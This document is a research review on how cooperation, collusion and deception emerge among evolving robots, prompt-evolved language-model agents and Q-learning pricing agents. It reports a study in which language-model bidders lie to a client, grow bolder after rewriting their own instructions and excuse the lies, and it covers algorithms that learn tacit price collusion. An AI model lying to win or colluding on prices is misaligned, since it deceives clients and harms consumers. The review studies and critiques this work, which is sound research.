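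In a second experiment, the researchers let the flashing itself evolve. They measured how well blue light indicated the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 for no information to 1 for a perfectly predictable direction. The measure peaked at 0.12 in generation 16, then dropped sharply over the next 30 generations as robots stopped lighting up at the food. After generation 52, robots were less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

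The robots never completely stopped lighting up near food. As the light became a less reliable sign of food, other robots responded to it less, so lighting up while feeding became less of a disadvantage and selection against it weakened. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. A small sample of robots could therefore give a misleading picture of the population.

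Making mutations 100 times rarer in the second half of the run reduced lighting near the food by a third, but it did not reduce the information available to other robots. With fewer harmful mutations, more robots found the food and stayed there, so more of them could emit light near it.

Relatedness mattered in a similar way in other studies. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* evolved pairs of robots that could help each other but had no memory of the past. In all ten runs with unrelated partners, the robots became efficient foragers that helped less often than chance, whereas robots paired with clones of themselves helped a great deal. *Conflict of interest and signal interference* reports an experiment in which chemical signalling between living bacteria broke down as relatedness fell.

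Agents that run on the same language model but compete through different prompts resemble the unrelated robots in one respect: they lack the identical robots' reason to cooperate. The identical robots cooperated because whatever one of them earned helped to copy the genes that all ten shared. Selection among the agents copies prompts, so what one agent earns does not help to copy another's prompt.

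### What size alone produced

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations that evolved populations of more than 60,000 agents, each with its own small neural network. The work comes from Harvard's Kempner Institute, whose account of it, *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), describes a world with 10,000 agents on a grid of about a million squares.

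These agents have no score to maximise. An agent that gathers enough water, energy and biomass can make a mutated copy of itself, and one that runs out of something essential soon dies. On the map the researchers studied most, agents that wander inland from the sea often cannot find their way back. They die on land and leave their biomass there, so the sea gradually runs out of food. The population can escape this decline if agents evolve to walk inland, eat and return to the water.

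Agents with a built-in compass evolved these trips in all four runs in each of the three largest worlds, but in only two of four runs in the smallest. Without a compass, the trips appeared in only one of 20 runs, in the largest world, and the population died out in every run at the four smaller sizes. Bejjani and colleagues also ran 192 simulations in two of the worlds, one with 16 times the area of the other. In the larger world, populations died out at about one twenty-fifth the rate in the smaller one, and the trips emerged at about six times the rate. The trips emerged at about 35 times the rate when agents had a compass.

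Size helped because a large population is less likely to die out through an early accident and produces more mutants, one of which may discover something useful. But for the inland trips, population size mattered less than what the agents could sense.

The paper reports foraging and predation, but no cooperation or signalling. Sighted agents rarely attacked, and they made about 75 kills per 100 attacks, after which they could eat what their victims had been carrying. The experiment is good evidence that some behaviours appear reliably only in large populations, but its design made collusion hardly possible at any population size. The agents had no memory, so they could not punish a neighbour for earlier actions, and they had no channel for messages. The nearest thing to a signal was an inherited colour that sighted agents could see.

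### Strategies passed on in words

With language models, the inherited strategy can be text, and the model can write the variations. Vallinder and Hughes used this method to study cooperation between strangers. In their Donor Game, each of 12 agents starts with 10 units of a resource. In every round, half the agents are donors, and each donor decides how much to give its partner, which receives twice that amount. All the agents can gain if everyone is generous, but each does better by keeping its own units.

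No two agents meet twice, so agents can benefit from generosity only through reputation. A donor sees what share of its resources the partner gave away in the previous round, then what the recipient of that gift had given before, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and this repeats for ten generations. The prompt tells agents to maximise their final resources and says that the best half will survive. Unlike the robots, these agents can reason about the contest.

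The 2024 study used models that are now several generations old. Over five runs with each model, average resources rose from generation to generation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and declined with GPT-4o. Cooperation developed in only three of the five Claude runs. The first generation gave away between 50% and 54% of its resources on average in those three runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation cannot develop below some threshold of initial generosity. Game theory gives reason to expect such a threshold, since conditional cooperators die out if they are too rare, but five runs are too few to locate it.

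The researchers also let donors spend units to destroy twice as many of their partner's. This made the Claude populations richer and the Gemini populations much poorer. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters, while Claude agents did so in 0.06%. The threat of punishment alone may have kept Claude agents generous, as it keeps members of a stable cartel cooperating, but the experiment does not establish that.

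Vallinder and Hughes warn that an ability to evolve cooperation could serve collusion equally well, for instance among agents that represent rival firms.

It is less clear that selection produced the cooperation. When Claude wrote strategies for new agents, they were often more generous than the survivors' strategies it had just read, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. If Claude tends to make strategies more generous when revising them, cooperation would have increased even with survivors chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility and leave testing it to later work.

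### Prompts copied from the profitable

An experiment from October 2026 included such a test. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created populations of 20 agents that sold answers to arithmetic problems. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, which involved multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers.

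Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, they paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, there were no fines, but agents paid 1 unit for every token they wrote (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

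In the first market, an agent that answers correctly with probability p earns an average of 100 − 500(1 − p) units per round, so it must be right 80% of the time to break even. The first generation was right 37% of the time, which loses an agent 215 units a round and bankrupts it within about five rounds. In the second market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer. The first generation used 309, so it lost money almost as quickly.

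Nobody told the agents how the market paid, that they could go bankrupt, or whether their answers were right, and they had no memory of earlier rounds. The instruction for rewriting prompts did not mention the market either. Even a model that recognised the set-up as an experiment could not have known whether to be accurate or brief.

The researchers ran each market ten times, and also ran a control without selection ten times. The table shows averages over the ten runs. The last column shows how many of the 20 original prompts still had descendants at the end.

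| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Original prompts with descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

In the market that fined errors, the surviving prompts contained instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations. In the market that charged for tokens, the surviving prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Competition in the token market was severe. The average agent was still losing money at the end, since the 160 tokens it used cost more than the 100 units it earned. In eight of that market's ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single original prompt.

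Accuracy collapsed in the second market, even though nothing there rewarded wrong answers. This model is more accurate when it writes out its working, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, making them what biologists call correlated traits. Pilgrim and colleagues chose two traits with a well-known connection to make the effect easy to see, and acknowledge that other connections may be harder to anticipate.

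The agents never dealt with each other, so they could not collude. The wrong answers were not deceptive in any useful sense, because agents were paid for an answer whether or not anyone believed it. The result still matters for deception because a harmful trait can spread without anyone rewarding it. If agents with a trait that customers reward, such as a confident manner, also tended to be readier to mislead, selection for that trait could make misleading agents more common. Testing this would require a separate experiment.

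### The neutral control

The control runs had no money. Each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts. Being accurate gave an agent no advantage, yet average accuracy rose from 38% to 67%.

This rise might be due to chance. Its p-value was 0.117 after correction for the paper's 12 statistical tests, so the ten runs neither establish nor rule out a real trend. Token use increased too, and one plausible explanation is that Claude, when asked to vary a prompt, tends to elaborate it in ways that encourage more careful work.

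Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points in the market that fined errors, but it also rose by 29 points in control populations that had no selection, so selection cannot be credited with the full rise. It probably did contribute, since the final accuracy of 94% was significantly higher than the control's 67%. There is no similar evidence that selection increased token use, because the final figures of 443 and 383 were not significantly different. The collapse in accuracy when tokens cost money is stronger evidence of selection's effect, because it went against any drift that occurred without selection.

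The robot experiments included comparable checks, using colonies with disabled lights and robots that flashed at random. Vallinder and Hughes could have added one by choosing each generation's survivors at random and changing nothing else. If Claude's populations still became more generous, the cause would be how Claude rewrites strategies.

A neutral control matters more with language models than it did in older simulations. Flipping random bits, as in Axelrod's model, only pulls a population towards a random mixture of strategies. A language model's rewrites reflect its training and may push every prompt in the same direction. Without a neutral control, researchers can mistake one model's bias for an effect of competition, and the result may disappear with a different model.

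### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

*Evolving Deception* reports that language-model agents competing for contracts "evolve" towards lying. In each contest, two bidders, each with a private profile of its real abilities, try to win over a client. In one example, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder is a junior developer who needs 21 days and the other is a senior developer who charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly offer what the client wants. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders write, while a separate GPT-4o auditor compares their statements with their profiles. The researchers wrote 50 such scenarios and tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

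After a session, one bidder learned whether it had won, reflected on why, and rewrote its own instructions. It did this only once. Such self-revision fits Axelrod's trial-and-error reading of evolution, but it involves no selection, because no population of bidders was copied or eliminated. The paper describes deception as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that rare alternatives cannot displace once it is common, but an experiment with one revision and no population cannot test that claim.

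Bidders were already lying before the revision, when their prompt only told them to highlight their strengths and persuade the client. They made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions, depending on the model. After the revision, they did so in 90% to 98%. The share of turns containing a falsehood rose more. For GPT-5, it went from 64% to 78%, and the model's win rate rose from 6% to 48%.

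The win rates are hard to interpret. The client was told to choose one of the two bidders, but in the single-pitch baseline contests no model won more than 12% of the time on either side. Most contests therefore seem to have had no winner, and it is unclear how much of the later improvement came from better lies.

The false claims do not look like mistakes. When the researchers asked agents that had freely revised their strategy to assess their own statements, the agents acknowledged all the deception the auditor had found. Some excused it. One called it bluffing, and another cited its instructions to win.

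The researchers also gave some agents advice before the agents revised their strategies. This part used three models and ten scenarios, and the original prompt allowed bidders to lie. Agents encouraged to deceive did well, and their strategies carried over to nine new scenarios, where two of the models won every contest. The researchers advised others not to lie because getting caught would ruin their reputation. With this advice, Gemini also won every contest in the scenarios where it had revised its strategy. But the advice did not make the agents honest. They made false claims in only about 40% of turns, yet Gemini and Kimi K2 made more than five distinct false claims per session, compared with fewer than four for agents that had revised freely.

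Lying helped bidders in this setting partly because the client was easy to fool. It was told to consider whether a bidder had explicitly promised to meet the requirements, but it could not verify promises or remember who had broken them. It was also a fixed model, so it never learned to discount such claims.

The experiment also had no equivalent of the neutral control, which would have been a run in which agents rewrote their instructions without learning whether they had won. Some of the increase in false claims may have come from the rewriting itself, since a model revising a sales pitch may well make it bolder regardless of the client's decision.

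## Price-setting agents trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learners adapt individually, without selection. Economists have used them to test whether sellers that start with no information about their market or each other will learn to keep prices high. These sellers are incentivised and cannot send messages.

### How Q-learning works

Most of these experiments use Q-learning. A Q-learning seller keeps a table with a row for every situation it can recognise, called a state, and a column for every price it can charge. The entry Q(s, a) is the estimated long-run profit, discounted by δ, from charging price a in state s. After each period, the seller updates the one entry it has just used:

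new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)].

Here π is the profit the seller has just earned, s′ is the state it has reached, and the last term is the highest entry in the row for s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, controls how far each new experience moves the estimate.

Suppose α is 0.1, δ is 0.95 and the old entry is 5. The seller earns 0.3, and the best entry in its next row is 6. The bracketed term is 0.3 + 0.95 × 6 = 6, so the entry rises to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 6 = 5.1.

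A seller picks a price at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the highest-rated price. Without the random choices, it might never try a better one. Researchers often start with ε at 1 and let it shrink towards zero, so that sellers explore first and later use what they have learned.

This procedure finds the best strategy for one learner in a stable environment under fairly general conditions, but that guarantee does not extend to two learners, because each is part of the other's environment. Seller A's profits depend on B's prices, so A's table reflects how B used to behave. When B updates its table and changes its prices, A's estimates go out of date, and A's response then makes B's estimates out of date. This cycle continues until the sellers stop exploring.

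### The founding experiment

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two Q-learning sellers in a market for similar but not identical products. Each unit costs 1 to make, and seller 1's share of the customers is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/μ) / [e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1].

The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. The parameter μ, which is 1/4 in the main experiment, measures how different the products are. The share of customers who buy nothing rises from 6% at the competitive price of 1.47 to 27% at the monopoly price of 1.93.

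The sellers could choose among 15 evenly spaced prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. They remembered only the previous period's pair of prices, which gave 225 possible states and a table of 3,375 entries, one for each price in each state. The discount factor was 0.95, well above the roughly 0.40 needed for the threat of a permanent price war to support the monopoly price in this market. For two sellers of identical products, the threshold is 0.50.

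A session ended when neither seller's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods in a row. This took from about 400,000 to several million periods, depending on how long the sellers explored. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings.

They measured the outcome by the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

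Profit gain places sellers' profits on a scale from 0% (competition) to 100% (a perfect cartel). If each seller would earn 100 under competition and 150 under monopoly, and actually earns 140, the profit gain is (140 − 100) / (150 − 100) = 80%.

Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, the agents' average profit gain ranged from 70% to 90% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit. In the combination that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, it was 85%, which in this market means about 44% more profit than under competition.

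Sellers could also earn high profits by failing to learn that undercutting is profitable, so Calvano and colleagues tested two settings in which collusion could not work. Sellers with no memory cannot punish a price cut, and punishment does not deter sellers with a very low δ. The profit gain was small in both settings. At δ = 0.35, for example, it was 16%, and a gain of up to 12% could arise merely because the exact competitive price was not among the 15 options.

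In their main test, Calvano and colleagues took sellers that had finished learning and forced one to undercut its rival for a single period, while the rival followed its learned strategy. On average, the rival cut its own price in the next period, from 1.78 to about 1.54. The two then gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. The retaliation made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

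When the forced price cut was small, both sellers cut their prices further in the next period. This makes sense as a punishment and would be unlikely if prices were merely drifting back to their resting point. The sellers never learned to punish a cut with a permanent price war, as in the textbook cartel. Random exploration would eventually have started one and trapped them both in it.

Calvano and colleagues also changed the market in several ways, one at a time.

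| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's unit cost is a quarter of the other's | 71% |
| Demand varies at random, moderately | 80% |
| Demand varies at random, strongly | 70% |
| 100 possible prices | 70% |
| A seller enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |

Adding sellers weakened collusion, as theory predicts, but part of the decline occurred because learning became harder. The table grows to about 50,000 entries with three sellers and more than 750,000 with four, while the amount of exploration stayed the same. When the researchers let three sellers explore more, the gain rose to nearly 75%. Random entry and exit reduced collusion the most, because punishments became so mild that undercutting was often profitable.

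How sellers take turns also affects prices. In Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021), Q-learning sellers took turns setting prices. They reached collusive equilibria when there were few possible prices, but as the number increased, they tended to end up in price cycles still above the competitive level.

### High prices without punishment

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, simulated two sellers of identical products that cost 2 to make, with customers willing to pay up to 10. The sellers gave no weight to future profits, so the threat of punishment could not have kept prices high. Sellers that learned only from the price they had actually charged (asynchronous learning) still settled well above 2. When sellers also calculated what each alternative price would have earned against the rival's current price (synchronous learning), prices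 quickly fell to just above 2.

Asynchronous sellers can get stuck at a high price. Suppose a seller tries a price of 6 while its rival charges 5. It sells nothing, so its entry for 6 falls. Later both sellers charge 9 and share the customers. A price of 6 would now win the whole market, but the entry for 6 still reflects the earlier failure, so the seller has no reason to try it again.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found a related problem in the learning rule itself, which they call spontaneous coupling. They had two learners without memory play a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier in this report, the coupling works roughly as follows. While both learners defect, they constantly update their estimate of what defection earns, and it falls towards the low payoff of 1. They seldom update their estimate for cooperation.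 Once defection looks worse than cooperation, both switch, and each earns 3. An occasional random defection then earns one of them 5, defection looks attractive again, and the cycle restarts. The learners therefore cooperate part of the time, although neither can reward or punish the other.

Abada and Lambin (2023) studied the same question in an electricity market. They simulated a few agents that used batteries to buy and sell electricity, and that saw only past market prices and their own payoffs. The agents soon made seemingly collusive decisions, which the researchers think could result from imperfect exploration. The researchers also found that a regulator could improve the outcome by intervening while the agents were learning.

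Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) replied in *Algorithmic collusion*, accepting that such "spurious" collusion exists but attributing it to how the sellers had explored. The sellers in the study by Asker and colleagues started with very high estimates for every price. Instead of exploring at random, they tried each price until its estimate fell to a realistic level. Calvano and colleagues compared the two methods in a rebuilt market with a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. Sellers without memory settled on prices well above cost when they started with high estimates, but at about 1.07, the lowest profitable price available, when they started with neutral estimates and explored at random.

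They then gave the sellers a one-period memory. Random explorers priced competitively when δ was low and earned more than 80% of monopoly profits when it was high enough. These sellers also punished forced price cuts. Sellers that began with high estimates charged high prices even when δ was close to zero, and did not punish cuts. This is good evidence that two different processes can produce the same price, and that forcing a price cut can help tell them apart.

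However, when Asker and colleagues added random exploration to their own sellers, prices fell only to a limited extent. This is compatible with the reply's result, because these sellers still started from high estimates, whereas the reply's random explorers did not. Asker and colleagues lowered prices much more effectively by giving sellers one piece of economic knowledge, that demand does not rise when the price does. A seller could then infer that it would have sold at least as much at a lower price.

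Sellers using perfect synchronous learning still charged more than the competitive price when they valued future profits and remembered past prices, though significantly less than asynchronous learners. Asker and colleagues attribute part of this increase to the threat of lower future profits. But comparisons with sellers that could not respond to past prices showed that much of the gap between actual and competitive prices was not due to punishment. Retaliation and poor learning can evidently both raise prices in the same market.

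Firms that profit from the exploration problem may also have no incentive to fix it, so it may persist even though better algorithms exist. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2023) analysed a game in which two firms first choose how much their Q-learning algorithms will explore, then collect the long-run profits. In every equilibrium, both firms earn more than in the competitive equilibrium. Their algorithms tend to explore more than would be best for joint profit, but not enough to restore competition.

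### Whether the punishments are real

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) give the most detailed criticism of the founding experiment in *Artificial Collusion*. They reduced the 15 prices to two, the competitive price and the monopoly price, which turns the market into a prisoner's dilemma. A seller with a one-period memory then has only 16 possible strategies, so the researchers could check all 256 pairs.

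At most three of these pairs are equilibria. In one, both sellers always charge the low price. In another, they charge the high price under the threat of a permanent price war. The third is "win-stay, lose-shift", in which sellers charge the high price if both charged the same price last time, and the low price otherwise. If one seller cuts its price, both charge the low price once and then return to the high one.

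In 1,000 runs, 41% of pairs ended in win-stay, lose-shift; 2.4% ended in the permanent price war strategy and 3.6% in constant low prices. The other 53% were not in equilibrium, so at least one seller in each pair could have earned more by changing its strategy. Both sellers still charged the high price about 75% of the time, which collusive equilibria cannot fully explain.

The two-price model also helps explain why learning takes so long. While a seller chooses most of its prices at random, it barely responds to its rival's past prices, so the rival gains little by rewarding or punishing it. With the settings den Boer and colleagues used, win-stay, lose-shift became an equilibrium only after about 12,300 periods, when ε had fallen below 0.29. The two sellers then had to discover the high price by chance at nearly the same time, while random moves were becoming rarer.

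These results don't transfer directly to a setting with 15 prices. In the original experiment, about half the sessions reached an equilibrium, and sellers on average lost only 0.2% by not choosing the best response. But den Boer and colleagues point out that sellers can be close to an equilibrium without colluding, and they argue that the forced price cut can't show whether the sellers are colluding either.

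They support this with an example in which seller A tolerates being undercut, while seller B retaliates. If the researcher forces A to cut its price, both sellers charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high price, and A loses money overall. Although this looks like successful punishment, B keeps its price high only because it has not learned that it could undercut A forever without retaliation.

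The example shows that forcing one seller to cut its price is not enough to establish that both are deterred from cutting. It weakens the overall result less, because forcing B to cut its price would reveal the problem. If such lopsided pairs had been common among the identical learners in the original experiment, forced cuts should have been profitable quite often, but they were profitable in fewer than 5% of cases. Those sellers probably deterred each other in most sessions, even if many of their strategies were not exactly optimal.

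### Speed, numbers and unlike sellers

Both sides now accept that independent learners can reach high prices without communicating or intending to collude. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) adds a proof that covers any number of Q-learning firms and any finite set of prices. The proof gives conditions under which high prices persist once the firms stop experimenting, and a minimum probability that such prices will emerge. The two sides still disagree about whether this would happen in a real market. The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that this "remains to be seen" and that competition authorities do not yet have reason to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms.

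The most obvious difficulty is how long learning takes. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that at δ = 0.95, a seller's earnings after the first 165 periods contribute less than 0.1% of its discounted profit, but learning takes at least 2,400 times as long. During those 165 periods, the sellers choose almost every price at random. They still earn a profit gain of about 50%, simply because most of the 15 available prices are above the competitive one. If the range of prices were centred on the competitive price, random pricing would earn them over a fifth less than competition would.

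A discount factor (δ) of 0.95 is too low for software that changes prices every day. Raising δ gives later profits more weight, but Q-learning works poorly when δ is very close to 1. In the two-price model, the share of runs that ended in collusive equilibria fell to zero as δ approached 1, even when the researchers slowed the decline in exploration.

Firms could also train their algorithms in a simulation before using them. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing trained sellers with new partners and turning off exploration. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, which means most of what a seller had learned applied only to its old partner. The new pairs then learned to raise prices again in less than a tenth of the original time, though not quite to the same level. Den Boer and colleagues object that a firm can learn what its customers will pay only by selling to them. Pre-training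 therefore shortens the process, but the algorithms still need to learn in the market.

Deep reinforcement learning may shorten the learning time further, because it replaces the table with a neural network, so one experience can change the estimates for many similar prices. According to *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026), Hettich found that deep Q-networks reach collusive outcomes faster than sellers with tables. In their reply, Calvano and colleagues describe a similar result by Frick, whose algorithms learned to punish and cooperate much faster than Q-learning. But Den Boer and colleagues report that Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov found that more sophisticated algorithms moved towards competitive prices. These results do not yet establish how a more capable learner would behave in general.

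Firms would also have to choose compatible algorithms. Den Boer and colleagues had Q-learning compete against Exp3, a standard method that favours the prices that have earned the most so far and ignores how rivals respond. They set the discount factor δ at 0.9999, which corresponds to daily price changes at an interest rate of 3.7% a year, and converted total discounted profit to the same scale as the profit gain.

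| | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses Q-learning | 49% | 26% |
| Firm uses Exp3 | 62% | 37% |

The choice of algorithm is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm earns more with Exp3 whatever its rival uses, but both firms earn less if they both choose it than if neither does. Firms that decide independently therefore have a reason to abandon the pairing that produced high prices in the simulations. This argument is weaker if many firms buy the same software from one supplier, or if they can observe and respond to each other's choice of algorithm. Differences between sellers may also help to raise prices, and *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) supports the view that asymmetric pricing technology can increase collusion.

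Evidence on larger markets is limited. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that, with few exceptions, research on learning agents concerns markets with two sellers. Asker and colleagues found that five sellers showed little tendency towards high prices, but those sellers gave no weight to the future and so had no reason to deter price cuts. The largest market in the founding experiment had four sellers. The theorem for any number of firms shows that high prices can persist in a larger market, but not that they are likely to.

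Q-learning's relevance to real markets is also unclear. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) observes that there is no evidence that firms commonly use it to set prices. Studies of real sellers, including petrol stations, have linked pricing software to higher margins, but usually cannot identify the mechanism.

Real markets also change while sellers learn. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) points out that most theoretical work on algorithmic collusion assumes a repeated prisoner's dilemma with fixed payoffs. Calvano and colleagues included random demand in the founding experiment, but the shocks lasted only one period and affected all sellers. If one firm's costs or demand changed lastingly, which they did not test, sellers would face much the same problem as the firms in Green and Porter's model, because a rival's low price could mean either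 cheating or lower costs.

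## Reinforcement learners in social dilemmas and signalling games

A seller in the pricing experiments cooperates by choosing one number, but most real cooperation takes longer. A fishing crew that wants to preserve its stock has to decide where to fish and when to stop throughout a season, and it may still be learning how to do this while it works out whether restraint is worthwhile. From 2017 to 2021, researchers studied such problems by putting reinforcement learners in small video-game worlds. Separate experiments let learners send each other messages. These agents are primitive by today's standards, but since 2025 researchers have begun running similar experiments on language models.

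### Cooperation as a policy

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, defined a social dilemma in which cooperation belongs to a whole policy and not to a single move. To test whether a game qualifies, they sort trained policies into cooperative and defecting ones according to some measured behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks. They then pair the policies and record what each earns over a whole game. R is the average reward when both cooperate and P when both defect. If only one defects, it earns T and its partner earns S. The game is a sequential social dilemma if

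R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S.

The third condition means that mutual cooperation yields more than taking turns exploiting each other. The last two, greed (T > R) and fear of being exploited (P > S), are the reasons to defect. The prisoner's dilemma used earlier in this report, with R = 3, P = 1, T = 5 and S = 0, has both.

In Gathering, the first of the two games, two agents collect apples that grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits take the rival out of the game for a set time. Firing earns no reward directly, but removing the rival leaves all the apples to the shooter. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often where apples grew back slowly and where hits removed the rival for longer. Where apples were plentiful, the agents rarely fired at each other.

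In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves chasing a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain radius earns a reward, which is larger if both are there. A larger group bonus or a wider radius led to more joint hunting. Some wolves found each other first and then hunted together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

Both games can reduce to a prisoner's dilemma, yet a larger neural network made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to which behaviour is harder to learn in each game. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, while in Wolfpack, hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. The comparison used only two network sizes, but the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that greater capability favours the harder behaviour. A cartel that needs careful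 coordination might then become more likely as agents improve. The study did not test this, because neither game had a third party to exploit.

Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games, although in theory patience helps sustain a cartel. In Gathering, this is probably because the reward for an attack comes later, when the agent can collect apples without competition.

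### A commons that recovered through conflict

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put 12 learners on a shared field of apples. A picked apple was more likely to grow back if others remained nearby. The chance was 10% per step with more than four apples nearby and zero with none, so an area picked clean stayed bare until the game restarted, after about 1,000 steps. Here too, agents could fire a beam that removed its target for 25 steps.

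For about 900 games, the agents moved clumsily and did not deplete the field. Then they became good at harvesting. At the worst point, they emptied the field about halfway through each game and collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random. The harvest began to recover around game 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above its original level.

The agents learned to shoot each other with a beam that temporarily removed them from the game, and the apples recovered because fewer agents were on the field at any time. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents used up the apples much sooner. The researchers detected the conflict because they measured how much time agents spent out of the game as well as how much they harvested. Someone who looked only at total payoff could mistake this result for cooperative restraint, just as a high price can be mistaken for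 evidence of a cartel.

Late in training, an agent got more reward by firing its beam than by not firing, whatever the others did, although the group's total reward would have been highest with seven agents that never fired. When only one agent had a working beam, it drove the others out of a small territory and harvested there sustainably. On maps where walls made a territory easy to defend, the first agent to learn to defend one took most of the apples for a long time. This behaviour is exclusion rather than collusion, because none of it required agents to coordinate.

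### Unfamiliar partners

These agents met only partners that had trained alongside them. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced more than 80 tests of how agents behave with strangers. Developers may train their agents in each game world without limit. The test then keeps the world the same but adds a background population of unfamiliar agents. In some tests the unfamiliar agents are a minority, and in others the trained agents must fit in with an established majority. A third kind of test fills the world with copies of one policy to show what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

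Agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often performed worse with unfamiliar partners than agents trained to maximise their own reward. This is probably because the group-reward agents had trained only with partners that had the same objective, so they never learned to protect themselves. Similarly, Q-learning sellers in the pricing experiments lost most of their extra profit when researchers gave them new partners. These results suggest that cooperation or collusion between agents trained together may not survive in a mixed population.

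Melting Pot's games had 2 to 16 players and excluded communication through language, so they could not test lying in messages. In one game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, players can watch what a rival collects, which makes feints possible, but the main score measured reward and did not identify feints. Researchers still use sequential social dilemmas as tests, for example in *SocialJax* (2025).

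### Strategies nobody planned

The best-known example of unplanned strategy comes from OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), in which teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers played hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them, and seekers earned the opposite. The agents received no reward for touching objects.

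After about 25 million games, hiders learned to build shelters by locking boxes in place. Another 75 million games later, seekers used ramps to climb in, and after 10 million more, hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them there. The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, seekers began to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because an agent could push itself along even when off the ground, and a box it was gripping moved with it. Hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

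The agents also exploited small errors in the physics simulation. Box surfing is good evidence that competing agents find strategies the designers missed, but because it depended on a peculiarity of the simulator, it is poor evidence about which strategies would appear elsewhere.

The amount and variety of training also mattered. With the two smallest batches of experience per update, agents never learned to defend against ramps, and less varied worlds produced fewer stages. A researcher who stops early, or simplifies the world to save money, may miss the behaviour of interest. In the main experiments all agents shared one network, but agents with separate networks also went through all six stages, though more slowly, so the strategies did not depend on identical agents. Baker and colleagues tracked how agents moved and locked objects but did not measure deceit, and a hider behind a wall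 conceals itself without sending a false signal.

### Learned messages under conflict of interest

Deceit is easier to measure when agents can send messages. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew only its own values for the items. They took turns making proposals until one accepted the other's latest offer, and neither got anything if time ran out first.

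The agents could exchange strings of symbols that initially had no meaning and did not bind the sender. In some runs they could also see each other's proposals, which were binding if accepted. Whether a message is binding matters in theory. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) distinguishes cheap talk from costly signals and from persuasion, in which a sender commits in advance to what it will reveal. It notes that all three occur in multi-agent reinforcement learning, usually without being named.

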